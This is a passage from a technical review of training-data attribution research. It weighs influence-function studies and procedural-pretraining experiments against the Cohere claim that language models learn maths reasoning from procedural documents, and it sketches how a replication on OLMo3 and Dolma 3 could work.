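Chang and colleagues also grouped facts by how many C4 passages mention both halves of the fact, such as a college and its country. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact. The share fell for facts with more than 10,000. The researchers attributed part of the drop to badly formed questions in that group and part to saturation, in which a model learns a common fact early and another statement of it changes the finished model very little.

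The drop makes saturation a practical concern for the very common sums in the Cohere answer search, but the size of the drop is uncertain because of the badly formed questions.

The researchers also compared facts the model knew with facts it got wrong, scoring the correct answer in both cases. Sentences stating the fact ranked about equally high for both groups. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, was 0.358 for known facts and 0.379 for those the model got wrong.

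A high rank means a document would make an answer more likely, but doesn't by itself show that the model got the answer from that document. The comparison with Cohere's results is imperfect because Ruis and colleagues scored whatever their models wrote, including wrong answers, but the same limit applies to documents that explain a procedure.

### Corrections the Cohere study could have used

Chang and colleagues tested a simple version of their method without curvature corrections. A sentence stating the fact appeared in the top ten results for 11% of facts, and dividing each gradient by its size raised this to 36%. Without that step, long, irrelevant passages tended to rank highest in C4.

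The Cohere results based on uncorrected scores should suffer less from this problem, because all the documents are 512 tokens long and the scores include a curvature correction. The unrelated lunar-eclipse page suggests that some of the problem remains.

Another correction deals with wording. Chang and colleagues found that passages resembling the question template kept appearing in the results for many different facts. To reduce this, they estimated which gradient directions were common to all the questions in the task and gave those directions less weight. The share of facts for which a sentence stating the fact ranked in the top ten rose from 41% to 50%.

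Applying this correction to the slope questions would reduce the effect of their shared layout and wording, but it would also weaken the signal of a shared procedure, because they all use the same steps to find a slope. The correction works for factual questions because the part they share is of no interest.

### Arithmetic in a public viewer

Chang and colleagues released an online viewer with the top passages for each question. Its arithmetic questions include 1,492 word problems and 2,000 simple calculations, 500 for each of the four operations. In the simple calculations, the first number is between 1 and 100 and the second is between 1 and 10.

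The 8B model, trained only on C4, answered only 9.7% of the simple sums and 1.6% of the word problems correctly. Even so, the top passages for the simple sums generally contained arithmetic, and those for the word problems generally contained mathematical operations and similar word problems.

This resembles the Cohere finding that influential documents for maths questions contain similar maths, but the model here mostly can't do the calculations. The researchers scored the correct answers rather than the model's own, so the rankings show what text would help the model get them right. Documents full of similar arithmetic can evidently rank at the top even when the model has no procedure to apply.

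Chang and colleagues don't report how often the top passages contained the exact sum in the question. Anyone could find out by running the Cohere study's answer search on the viewer. The most useful questions would be the roughly 190 simple sums that the model answered correctly. Chang and colleagues ranked the whole corpus, so nobody could object that the important documents were too rare to appear in a sample. A low count would still be ambiguous, because saturation could explain it.

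### Influence in fine-tuning data

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied EK-FAC to fine-tuning examples instead of pretraining text. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B base model on 100,000 maths examples and 75,000 coding examples, and estimated how much each example raised the average log-probability of 100 correct answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

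Maths examples had the most influence, as expected, but many coding examples also scored fairly high. This fits the Cohere study, where code was prominent among the top documents. Code was equally prominent at the bottom of the Cohere rankings, which these results don't explain because Kou and colleagues considered only examples with a positive influence. They also write that earlier work, apparently the Cohere study, showed that code in pretraining plays a critical role in mathematical reasoning. The Cohere rankings aren't enough to establish that.

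In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 questions with long worked solutions. Hard maths and hard coding problems had the most influence on its maths answers. When they changed the mixture to include more hard maths and more easy coding, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 10% to 20%. That is three more correct answers out of 30, so it is weak evidence that the influence scores were a good guide to choosing training data.

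Kou and colleagues' method for scoring parts of a training example is more useful for the Cohere question. They measured a sentence's contribution by deleting it and recalculating the example's influence. They could also split an example's score among its tokens. For maths, the most influential tokens were words that connect steps in the argument, while for code they were syntax markers.

Ruis and colleagues similarly noticed that the numbers in their maths questions seemed to matter little. Both observations fit a model that learns how an argument proceeds, but they also fit one that learns how solutions are usually phrased. Deleting sentences from the influential slope documents could help distinguish these explanations. If a document's influence score fell most when the formula was deleted, the formula would explain its rank better than the surrounding prose.

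Removing a document with a high influence score may not change a model's behaviour. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes using several attribution methods to find the documents behind various fine-tuned behaviours. Removing those documents was generally no more effective than removing random ones. The methods seemed to work on narrower fine-tuning where the researchers knew the source of the behaviour. The researchers' best guess is that the broad behaviours don't come from a small number of examples. If maths ability also depends on many documents that each contribute a little, deleting a few top-ranked pages would not be a fair test of the Cohere claim.

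### Another meaning of "procedural"

Two training experiments have titles that sound like tests of the Cohere claim. They use "procedural" in a different sense.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses "procedural data" to mean "the output of explicit algorithms". A program might print strings of correctly matched brackets, such as ([{}]), or lists with the repeated items removed. The text contains no explanation and usually no words. The bracket strings don't contain procedural knowledge in the Cohere study's sense. An essay explaining how to find a slope does, but it isn't procedural data. A page of solved sums printed by a program could meet both definitions.

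A third use of "procedural knowledge" is closer to Cohere's. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) applies the term to a datastore of 32 million entries built from worked-out solutions in maths, science and coding. The datastore is outside the model, so it has little bearing on what a model learns in pretraining.

Jiang and colleagues trained small models on procedural data before giving them ordinary training. In one test, a two-layer model had to find the value that went with a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. Its accuracy was 10% without the extra stage and 98% after training on bracket strings. Shuffling the symbols in the strings removed the benefit, so the improvement came from the structure of the sequences.

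They then tried larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on real text. After a short stage of procedural data, a model needed only 55% as much web text, 67% as much code and 86% as much maths to reach the same loss. The reduction was smallest for maths, where the dataset consisted of school-type problems, the material closest to the Cohere questions.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter study, tested arithmetic more directly with tiny models. Some trained first on a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes by a fixed rule. After further training on addition with the digits reversed, they averaged 91% accuracy, compared with 45% for models that had first learned to remove repeated items. For multiplication, training first on procedural data worked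 better than starting with web pages.

These experiments show that text containing none of the answers can improve a model's ability to calculate. The researchers changed the training data themselves, so their results are causal evidence, which the Cohere study lacks. The results make it more plausible that a model could learn something general from worked examples and apply it to new numbers.

But the small models also trained on the arithmetic task itself before the test, with questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, so the procedural data prepared them to learn arithmetic rather than teaching it to them. The results also can't show that explanations in ordinary language have the same effect, or that Cohere's much larger models learned from such explanations. A negative result would have been equally inconclusive, since a model that gains nothing from bracket strings might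 still learn from a page on slopes.

Shinnick and colleagues transferred only some of the parameters from one training stage to the next. For the recall task, keeping just the attention layers of one model gave 99% accuracy, compared with 19% for keeping the whole model. For reversed addition, the feed-forward layers were more useful than the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues found that both kinds of layer mattered for maths text in the larger models. These results strengthen the concern that the Cohere scores, which mostly leave out attention, miss part of what the influential documents contributed.

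Jiang and colleagues cite research by Nikankin and others, from about the same time as the Cohere study, as evidence that language models rely on surface-level heuristics instead of systematic procedures. If that applies to Command R, a page showing the steps of a calculation might teach the model a collection of shortcuts rather than the procedure. The page would still be influential and contain procedural knowledge. Influence scores would not show the difference, because they identify the text that supports an answer, not how the model computes it.

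### What a direct replication would need

OLMo3-7B and its training corpus, Dolma 3, are public, while Cohere has kept its base model and corpus private. Much of the heavy computation may also be done already. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips or the equivalent. In July 2026 they wrote on their project page that they were deliberately withholding the scores for individual documents, but HCAI-Lab now lists those scores as public, along with the stored document gradients.

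TrackStar compresses each document's gradient independently of the question, so the stored gradients can be reused for new questions. Researchers could calculate gradients for 20 slope questions and compare them with the stored ones. In the Cohere study, the compression was specific to the questions, so a new question would require another pass through all the documents.

A replication would need a random sample of the whole corpus, because the existing files leave out the dedicated code and maths sources. A sample of 5.68 million documents, the size of the Matlin sample, would cover about 0.45% of Dolma 3. It would have a 36% chance of including a calculation step found in 100 documents and a 99% chance of including one found in 1,000.

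Searching the full corpus for each step of each answer could fill the gap. Tools for this include *OLMoTrace*, which matches phrases in an OLMo model's output to its training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to study moral reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The matches favoured text from later stages of training, which contains more explanations written like the model's own. The paper warns that this could reflect how the model expresses its reasoning rather than where it acquired the underlying knowledge.

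A match for 62 − 19 = 43 would likewise show only that the step was in the training data. To find out whether the step affected the model's answer, the team would have to compare the influence scores of the matching documents with those of similar pages containing other subtractions, as Cohere could do with its own corpus.

The team would also need to ask each slope question in several wordings. Using both EK-FAC and TrackStar would show whether the results depend on the method, but this would take some engineering because the public EK-FAC implementation has a size limit.

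The unlearning test could address the claim in the Cohere title more directly than any ranking. The team could make one copy of the model forget pages that explain how to find a slope, and another copy forget the same amount of text containing the subtractions and divisions in the test questions. If the model relies on procedural knowledge, the first copy should lose more accuracy on slope questions, including new ones with numbers that appear in neither set of texts.
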